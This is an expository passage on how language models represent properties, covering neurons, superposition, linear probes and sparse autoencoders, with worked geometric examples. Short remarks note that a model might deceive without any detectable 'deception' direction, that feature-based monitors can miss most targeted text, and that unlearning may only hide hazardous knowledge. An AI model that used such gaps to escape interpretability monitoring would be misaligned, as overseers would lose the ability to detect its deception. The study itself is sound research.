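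Shone and Dunlap's results for facts are relevant to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument because they suggest that storage in these models is distributed without being an uninterpretable blend. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the facts did not have neurons of their own, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Whether one fact can be removed without disturbing its neighbours is a separate question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of deleting it.

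Some vehicles may be small groups of neurons, rather than single neurons or whole layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that matter for prompts calling for the article "an". Removing them changed the model's next-token probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero would mean no change. Removing all the other neurons in the same six layers, except four that are always active, gave only 0.053. The method left many prompts unexplained, perhaps because some computations use too many neurons for it to find.

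Not every neuron has a single content. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. Another neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automated interpretability score was 0.93. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron's inputs have anything in common.

These findings weaken Shea's objection to treating units as vehicles, which was that their contents tend to be long disjunctions, and they suggest a way to treat units as vehicles. Let *R* be the set of activation vectors in which a particular neuron is strongly active in one direction. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. For every vector in *R*, the neuron adds a similar multiple of the same fixed vector, so the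 vectors in *R* are alike in a way that matters to the network's operation. *R* therefore meets the similarity condition without depending on a researcher's choice of clusters, although the researcher still has to choose the threshold for strong activity.

The correlation condition must be tested separately for each neuron and each property. For some properties, a single neuron may not be the best vehicle. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

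Results about neurons also do not automatically apply to the residual stream, the vectors that pass between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to represent extra properties along overlapping directions, but does not expect this of the neurons. This is partly because the residual stream needs compression much more, and partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, a model's neurons could have clear contents even though the individual dimensions of its residual stream do not.

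## Superposed codes with more properties than dimensions

A layer of a language model may have a few thousand dimensions, but texts differ in far more ways than that. If every property needed its own dimension, the layer could not encode most of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can encode more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in state space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation and traces the modern idea to early studies of embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words.

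### Directions that add up

Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent properties as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the activation vector is a sum of such directions,

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is the direction for property *i* and *x*ᵢ is how strongly the property is present. Working out whether a photograph shows a dog may take a lot of non-linear processing. The hypothesis is only about the form in which the network stores the result.

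Word vectors provide some well-known evidence for linear codes. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". There is also a theoretical reason to expect them. Networks consist mostly of linear functions, and a unit that computes a weighted sum can read a property from a direction in one step. Networks can also use non-linear codes, but generally need more layers to read them.

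A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. Any further direction must overlap with at least one of these, so a reading along one direction will pick up some of the signal from an overlapping direction. Researchers call this interference.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would accept interference in exchange for encoding more properties. They generated lists of *n* numbers, each of which stood for one property. A number was zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress each list into *m* numbers and then rebuild it:

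*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The columns of *W* are the directions, *b* holds one constant per property, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on properties that the researchers had marked as important. Because they had made the data, they knew exactly which properties there were to encode, whereas nobody knows this for a language model.

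Without the ReLU, the network always kept the *m* most important properties, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when all the properties were usually present, but not when they were sparse. In one version with five properties and two dimensions, it encoded only two properties when none was sparse. At 80% sparsity it encoded four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it encoded all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

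Sparsity helps two properties share one dimension, with the first at +1 and the second at −1. If only the second is present, the reading for the first is −1, which the ReLU correctly changes to zero. The code fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*². Dropping one property instead causes an error whenever that property occurs. For properties that are either fully present or absent, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected squared error of 2*p*² for the shared code and *p* for a code that drops one property, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At 5% the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Without the ReLU, even the best reading would explain only half of the variance in each property, however rare the properties were.

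In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a property also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. A ReLU does not remove these readings because they are positive. The trained network learned slightly negative constants in *b*, so that the ReLU sets small readings to zero, and larger weights to offset the reduction in the larger ones.

### Three properties in a plane

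For three equally important and equally sparse properties in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Let *A* be the property of showing a dog, *B* of showing a bicycle and *C* of showing a piano. Their directions are 120° apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87).

No other arrangement of three directions in a plane has less total overlap than the triangle. According to Shi and colleagues, for *n* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs is at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 1.5. The triangle reaches it because each of its six ordered pairs contributes (−0.5)² = 0.25.

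If each property is either fully present or absent, there are eight possible combinations:

| In the photograph | Activation vector | Reading along *a* | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Bicycle | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | No |
| Piano | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | No |
| Dog and bicycle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | Yes |
| Dog and piano | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | Yes |
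| Bicycle and piano | (−1, 0) | −1 | No |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

Similarity between whole vectors is a poor guide to what the photographs have in common. A standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors for "dog and bicycle" and "dog and piano" have a cosine of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The vectors for a dog alone and a bicycle alone have the same cosine, even though only the first pair of photographs has an object in common.

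Grouping nearby vectors, as Shea proposes, would not produce a cluster for dogs either. The six non-zero vectors are the corners of a regular hexagon, and each is 1 away from its two neighbours and from the centre. The vector for "dog and bicycle" is therefore closer to the vector for an empty room, at the centre, than to the vector for "dog and piano", which is 1.73 away.

The whole vector also correlates less well with the world. The three directions add up to zero, so a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and a piano produces the same vector as a photograph with none of them. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that no method can recover some combinations, because the layer's output doesn't differ between them.

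### How often the directions cancel

A reading along a single direction avoids most of these problems. With a threshold of 0.25, the reading along *a* is correct about dogs for seven of the eight combinations and fails only when all three properties are present.

How often that happens depends on the photographs. Suppose the three properties occur independently, and compare a collection in which each appears in 5% of the photographs with one in which each appears in half:

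| | Each property in 5% | Each property in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of all three together | 0.000125 | 0.125 |
| Share of dogs that the reading misses | 0.25% | 25% |
| Probability of a dog if the reading is above 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of a dog if it is not | 0.013% | 20% |
| Share of the uncertainty about dogs that the reading removes | 99% | 55% |

The last row is the mutual information between the reading and dogs, divided by its highest possible value. In both collections, a dog is more likely when the reading is high, so the correlation condition holds. But the correlation is nearly perfect in the first collection and much weaker in the second, even though the directions and the threshold are the same.

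Independence matters as much as rarity, because the combinations of properties that cancel out have to be rare. If dogs, bicycles and pianos each appeared in only 5% of the photographs, but always together in the same living room, the layer would always produce the zero vector and the reading would not correlate with dogs at all. If the three never appeared together, the reading would be perfect even if each of them were common.

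This is another form of the reference-class problem. A network that learned the triangle because crowded photographs were rare in training would miss more dogs in photographs of flea markets. Hinton and colleagues' coarse codes failed in a similar way when several things were present at once.

Properties that vary in strength cause more errors. If a faint dog has a strength of 0.4 and a clear bicycle has a strength of 0.8, the reading along *a* is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the threshold misses the dog. Two properties are now enough to cause an error. In the sparse collection, a dog appears with exactly one of the other two properties in about 0.5% of photographs, 38 times as often as with both.

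### Components as vehicles

If a code is in superposition, the vehicle for *dog* has to be a component of the activation vector, such as its extent along *a*, rather than a whole vector or a cluster of vectors. Let *R*ₐ be the set of vectors that extend more than 0.25 in that direction. *R*ₐ contains the vectors for a dog, for a dog and a bicycle, and for a dog and a piano. As in the toy layer, these vectors meet the similarity condition if a unit in the next layer responds to what they share.

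The vector for "dog and bicycle" also extends 0.5 along *b*, so it belongs to the similarity class for bicycles as well as the one for dogs, and has a content from each. In the same way, a red square is both one of the red things and one of the squares. This differs from clustering, which puts each vector in a single class, but is close to Shea's more modest proposal, which treats most vectors as combinations.

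A vector doesn't determine the strengths of the properties that make it up. Adding equal amounts of all three directions changes nothing, so (1, 0) could be one part dog, or two parts dog with one part bicycle and one part piano. The vector (0.5, 0.87) could be a dog plus a bicycle, or a piano with a strength of −1. A researcher can rule out these alternatives by assuming that strengths are never negative and that as few properties as possible are present. That assumption is about the world, and it will be wrong for the photograph with all three. Readings are safer to work with than strengths, because the vector and the direction determine them without further assumptions.

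Superposition can also cause false alarms, although the triangle doesn't produce any when properties are all-or-nothing. Suppose the pentagon's directions are numbered 1 to 5 in order, so that 2 and 5 are the neighbours of 1. If properties 2 and 5 are present and property 1 is not, the sum is (0.62, 0), exactly along direction 1. A unit with a threshold of 0.5 would respond as if property 1 were there. If the unit's content is property 1, it has misrepresented the input, but its responses also fit the content *property 1, or both 2 and 5*. Here the disjunction problem arises from the geometry of the code, without any bad light or lookalikes. As with the horse detector, training offers a way to decide between the two contents. The response is an error if the weights took this form because they helped the network respond to property 1.

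### Layers with thousands of dimensions

In a plane, a third direction has to overlap heavily with at least one of the first two, but the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016.

But small overlaps add up. If *k* other properties are present and their directions are random, the typical interference with a reading is about √(*k*/4096). This is 0.1 for 40 properties and 0.5 for 1,000, which is as large as the overlaps in the triangle. So a wide layer can have directions for a huge number of properties, as long as only a small share are present at any time.

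The number of properties a layer can handle at once also depends on how one reads it. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that, for a single linear map to read every combination of *k* properties accurately, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of *k*. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector works with a width roughly proportional to *k*. Because a single unit in the next layer cannot run such a search, a researcher who does might recover a property that no single unit could detect, just as no single unit could separate "wig" and "leg" from "weg" and "lig".

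### Whether everything has a direction

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger networks with a separate unit for every property. If that were literally true, a long enough list of directions would describe everything a network computes. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called this view the strong feature hypothesis in 2024 and argued that it could be wrong.

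Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many properties as directions, and thinks the evidence for it is good. He doubts both claims that the strong version adds, which are that *all* of a network's computation works this way and that each direction has one meaning people can understand by itself.

One of his doubts is about what counts as a single meaning. Even an apparently simple concept like *dog* could be a compound of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have a direction for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. A direction could also have a function unrelated to the input. Computer programs often count how many times they have repeated a step, and a network might do something similar. The count would affect how the network operates, so the vectors for a given count could meet the similarity condition, but they may not correlate with any property of photographs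 or texts.

His deeper doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Suppose a chess program could move a knight only by consulting an internal statement of how knights move. Some process would have to read and apply that statement. If that process needed a statement of its own, and so on, the program would never move. Eventually some process must simply do the right thing, and the program's knowledge of the rule is then tacit in that process. Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no internal state that represents the reason for its choice. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that this regress had probably always ruled out versions of the hypothesis that give every direction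 an understandable meaning.

The regress shows that not everything a network can do depends on an explicit representation, but it doesn't show that any particular property lacks a direction. The best reply to Smith is that a unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so whatever it responds to is, at that point, an extent along a direction. If the result of a tacit process affects a later unit, it must change the extent along that unit's direction. Smith grants something like this for AlphaZero, since the program must at some point register which move it has chosen, though it need not register why.

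The reply has limits, because several units together can respond to a curved region, as in the small network where one of eight properties depended on a distance. A unit's direction may also correspond to nothing that people have a word for. But neither condition for representation requires the strong hypothesis. The claim that a direction represents dogs is only about that direction, so a researcher can test it without knowing how the rest of the network works.

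Smith's argument is a stronger objection to the idea of making a model safe by listing all its directions and checking that none is dangerous. A model might deceive people through a process that never produces an explicit state for deception, much as a bacterium pursues reproduction without representing it. Failing to find a direction for deception therefore would not show that the model was honest, though finding one could still be useful.

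### One direction with four effects

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) doubts that researchers should depend even on the weaker claim. He tests two ideas that Chris Olah set out in 2024: that as a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction, and that features combine by adding their vectors. The experiments use steering, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its output.

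Hewitt trained one steering vector that made a model do four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how much of it he added. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If the linear hypothesis held for every direction, adding more of a vector would produce more of the same effect, and adding two vectors together would produce both effects.

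These results suggest a problem with sets like *R*ₐ, which has a lower threshold but no upper one. If a network treats the same direction differently at different lengths, such a set may group together vectors that have nothing relevant in common.

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors for the purpose, so they may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Hewitt replies that the alternatives, such as the average difference between activations for two kinds of text, are no more natural, and he challenges critics to define "natural". The correlation condition suggests an answer. A vector that no actual input produces does not correlate with any property of inputs, so it does not represent one, whatever effect adding it has. On this view, Hewitt's vectors would count against claims about representation only if ordinary texts also put the model into such states. People who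 steer models need to know whether adding more of a vector will have a predictable effect, and the vectors are direct evidence against assuming that it will.

Hewitt acknowledges that his experiments are compatible with some directions being truly linear. The experiments therefore don't refute Smith's weak claim, but each direction needs its own evidence that it is linear.

### Superposition in large models

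The toy experiments show that networks can use superposition. It is harder to determine whether large language models do, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a hypothesis in November 2026.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were the original reason to suspect superposition, but they can also arise without it. If two properties have perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit, rotating both directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both properties. The directions are still perpendicular, so the properties don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlaps between directions, which this rotation doesn't change, and require that some method can recover the properties. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found neurons that respond to several properties in networks with enough dimensions to give each property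 its own. Random starting weights had placed several properties on one neuron, and training left them there.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders provide direct evidence of superposition, because they find more meaningful directions than a layer has dimensions. This would be decisive if each latent stood for a separate property that the model encodes. But researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, and Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

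The step that produces a language model's output is a clearer case. It has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, and the many tens of thousands of tokens far outnumber a typical layer's dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues studied this step in 2025. In their toy model, strong superposition made the error fall in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* grew. When they fitted a similar curve to openly available language models, the exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The match is encouraging, but as Shi and colleagues note, it does not show what causes the improvement throughout the network. Tokens are also pieces of text, so the result provides little evidence about properties like deception.

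Superposition may occur in only some parts of a model. Linsefors expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among neurons. She cites a method that splits a model's weights into working parts, which yielded fewer active parts than neurons. She limits her claim to models near full capacity, since compression is unnecessary when a model has capacity to spare. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, which also fits superposition in the residual stream better than superposition in the neurons.

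Cammarata has withdrawn the best-known example of superposition in an image model. He and Olah had found a car detector whose output seemed to spread across several dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of those neurons that later layers could read. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example. His criticism applies the similarity condition. The pattern across the dog neurons may have correlated with cars, but there was no reason to call it a vehicle for *car* without a later part of the network that responded to it.

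Computing with superposed properties is a separate problem, which a network would have to solve to simulate a larger one. In 2025 Braun and colleagues reported that a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate functions better than a network that computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the advantage disappeared once they removed an accidental mixing of the inputs from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixing and made large errors count for much more in training. Their network did learn to share neurons, using five to seven for each function and each neuron for 10 to 12 functions. Shi and colleagues review all three studies and conclude that the result depends on the combination of task, network design and error measure. Which properties get a direction can also be partly arbitrary. In *Emergent phases of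 superposition* (2026), narrow networks encoded some properties and dropped others even though all were equally important and common, while wide networks encoded every one.

If large models do use superposition, both their connections and their activations are harder to interpret. In the triangle, a unit that reads along *a* to detect dogs automatically has a connection of −0.5 from bicycles and from pianos, although its function involves neither. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, but less of a problem for explaining one particular answer, because most of the irrelevant properties are absent from any single input.

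Overlap can also reflect relationships between properties rather than interference. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions with human ratings for a fairly small set of meanings and found that models align the directions for related meanings instead of keeping them nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found something similar in toy models, where the network used properties that tended to occur together to help reconstruct one another, and their directions formed clusters and circles like those in language models. A photograph of a wolf might therefore produce a moderate reading along the direction for dogs because wolves and dogs have a lot in common, not because the layer has run out of room. A threshold set to exclude wolves would also discard information about that resemblance.

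## What probes and sparse autoencoders establish

Measuring an activation along a direction takes one line of arithmetic, but researchers have to find the direction first. They can train a probe on examples labelled for the property of interest, or train a sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands of directions without labels. Researchers then have to work out what each of those directions means.

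### A flat boundary

A linear probe for dogs calculates

Pr(dog | *a*) = σ(*w* · *a* + *c*),

where *a* is the activation vector, *w* contains one weight per unit, *c* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The researcher collects vectors for photographs with known labels and adjusts *w* and *c* until the correct labels get high probabilities. The network itself stays the same.

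The probe outputs "dog" when *w* · *a* + *c* is above zero. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The toy layer's set *R*, which contains every vector that extends more than 0.5 along *d*, is the half-space with *w* = *d* and *c* = −0.5.

A probe tests the correlation condition. If it does better on new photographs than always giving the more common answer would, then a photograph is more likely to show a dog when its vector is inside the half-space than when it is outside. The probe does not test the similarity condition, because the researcher chose the shape of the set before looking at any vectors. A half-space is a sensible choice, since a rectified unit in the next layer is also active on one side of a flat boundary, but the network may have no unit with weights like *w*.

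In a space of *m* dimensions, a flat boundary can also separate any *m* + 1 points however they are labeled, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. A probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore fit any labels for 4,097 photographs, even labels assigned by coin toss, so researchers measure accuracy on photographs they kept out of the training.

Testing on new photographs from the same collection can rule out a coincidence in the sample, but it can't rule out that the activations track grass. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there. The layer might instead encode mentions of weapons, which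 often lead to refusals. To show that the correlation with refusal is lawful, a researcher would need to test the probe on harmless requests that mention weapons and harmful ones that don't.

### Random labels

A flexible probe might learn to do a task by itself, using the activations only to look up which word it has been given. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. Each word kept its random label in every sentence, so a probe that had memorised the label could also get the word right in new sentences.

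They did the same for a second task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the random version, each word in the vocabulary always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

| Probe and task | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
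| One hidden layer, grammatical dependence | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity and recommend probes that score highly on it. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word, which helps it predict both real and random labels.

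Critics doubt that the difference measures what it is supposed to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the random task, so memorisation is the best strategy for the random task but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. If it were, probes should do equally well on any model's activations, but their accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

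This second criticism is right, and the experiment threatens the similarity condition rather than lawful correlation. ELMo's activations carry information about which word is present, so they also correlate with whether that word is on an arbitrary list. This correlation isn't an accident of the sample, since it holds in new sentences. But nothing about an arbitrary list would lead the network to treat its members alike. A probe can still reach high accuracy on random labels by finding a boundary around words that only the experimenter has grouped together.

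### Thousands of half-spaces

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. In its plainest form, it calculates

*f* = ReLU(*Ua* + *b*), *a*′ = *Vf* + *c*.

The encoder turns the activation vector *a* into a longer list *f*, whose entries are the activations of the latents. The decoder then adds up the columns of *V*, each multiplied by its latent's activation, to produce a rebuilt vector *a*′. Training minimises

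|*a* − *a*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector, and the second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero for any one input. Developers usually fix each column of *V* at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty on activity just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

Latent *i* is active when *u*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ is above zero, where *u*ᵢ is its row of *U*. Each latent therefore defines a half-space, as a probe does. For the triangle of dogs, bicycles and pianos, a latent with *u* = (1, 0) and *b* = −0.25 would be active for exactly the set *R*ₐ. In some newer designs, latents are active in regions that are not half-spaces. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active latents and sets the rest to zero, so whether a vector activates one latent also depends on how strongly it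 activates the others.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list that it learns. This method assumes the superposition hypothesis, which says that activation vectors have this structure. The training objective doesn't refer to the world or to the rest of the network. Accurate reconstruction shows that the latents preserve most of the information in the vectors, but a different list of directions might have done so too.

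Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector from about 20 of them, with some directions occurring far more often than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with as many latents as there were directions. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200.

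This was a hard test, with 32 directions for every dimension, and Korznikov and colleagues left out the correlations between properties found in real data. It still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the directions that produced them, even when the data fit its assumptions.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers correlate latents with the world when they label them. There are too many latents to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the descriptions and another test them, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, based each description on up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent, then tested it on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random texts that did not.

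A good score on this test is evidence for the correlation condition, but the equal numbers matter. Suppose that a latent's label is "dogs", and that dogs appear in 90% of the texts that activate it and 10% of those that do not. The label is then right for 90% of the test. If the latent is active for only 1% of ordinary texts, however, the share of ordinary texts about dogs that activate it is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8%.

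The latent is positively correlated with dogs, but a monitor relying on it would miss 92% of the texts that mention them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict a latent's activity whether it names what the latent responds to or something that merely accompanies it, and that the second kind of label may fail when the data change.

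Researchers can test whether a correlation is lawful by changing the data. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found latents in GPT-2 that were active for particular names, then tried reworded prompts, unfamiliar content words and names the autoencoder had not seen. The latents' pattern of activity could persist through these changes even when their effect on the model's answers weakened. Persistence through rewording is some evidence that a correlation is lawful, but these prompts all involved the same narrow task of choosing between two names.

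### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether label scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also replaced each word's input vector in the trained models with new random noise every time the word occurred.

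In the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained network, while labels for the control scored little better than chance. In the smallest models, labels for the random copies scored worse.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse before it reaches the network. Each word is rare and, except in the control, always enters as the same vector. If an input is a sparse sum *x* = *Mz*, where *z* lists which items are present, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

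*Wx* = (*WM*)*z*,

which is the same sparse sum with different directions. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small simulations, and some for the idea that random networks make their inputs sparser still, but they leave open which matters more.

Latents in a network with random, untrained weights can satisfy the correlation condition. If a latent is active only for the word "dog", its correlation with that word is lawful because the weights guarantee it. But training hasn't shaped the later layers to do anything useful with the set of vectors that activate the latent. A label score measures the correlation, and is not evidence that later layers make use of the set.

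Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores didn't reflect. In later layers, autoencoder latents for the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those for the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. They also cite a study of networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts aren't rare in the way words are.

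Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, training could move each decoder direction only slightly from its random starting point, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8. On the model Gemma 2 2B, labels for this version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

That result is less damaging than it looks, because almost any direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a random starting point. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target direction, which is more than the overlaps in the triangle. The encoder, which determines which vectors activate a latent, was also trainable.

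The version with a random, frozen encoder is a better test of the half-spaces. About 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the best latent for each of several concepts, such as a text's sentiment or programming language, its accuracy was 65%, against 70% for a fully trained autoencoder and 50% for guessing. There are 73,728 latents, and some random half-spaces will contain more French or more Python than others. The correlation condition is so easy to meet that finding a latent that meets it is weak evidence about what training put there. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

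### Different runs, different latents

If an autoencoder found the network's own groupings, training it again on the same activations should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other, and counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors.

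Separate sparse autoencoder training runs shared only 42% of 32,768 latents for a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, and only 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words.

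These results cast doubt on the similarity condition, because the network was identical in every run and the differences must come from the autoencoder. They don't affect the correlation condition, since a latent found in only one run can still correlate with court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

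The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoders' design and training. Autoencoders with a plain penalty on activity agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found that smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training also increased agreement, but adding latents reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the best defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, though they matched latents by comparing only decoder vectors, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and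 to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The labels of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable latents also occupied much the same region of state space in every run, though their individual directions differed. For example, the seven weekdays lie on a circle in a plane, and different runs might cover that plane with different sets of directions, with each set reconstructing the points well. The plane would then be a better candidate for the vehicle than any one latent.

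Comparing runs also requires a decision about what makes two latents the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare their decoder directions, *v*ⱼ · *v*ₖ, and how much they are active together,

E[*f*ⱼ*f*ₖ] / √(E[*f*ⱼ²] E[*f*ₖ²]),

where E is an average over inputs. They prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0. Suppose that one autoencoder has a latent for dogs, and another splits it into separate latents for beagles and for other dogs, with the same decoder direction for all three. By direction, the beagle latent is identical to the dog latent. If beagles account for a quarter of the dog latent's squared activation, the second measure gives only √0.25 = 0.5, and for the beagle latent and its sibling it gives 0. Goodman's question about the respect in which two things are similar therefore comes back for latents.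 A third option is to compare what happens to the network's output without each latent, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting that test alongside the cosines.

### How many latents to ask for

The number of latents developers give an autoencoder affects what it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity to every existing latent was below 0.7, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Latents with a similarity above 0.7 to an existing latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder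 already had.

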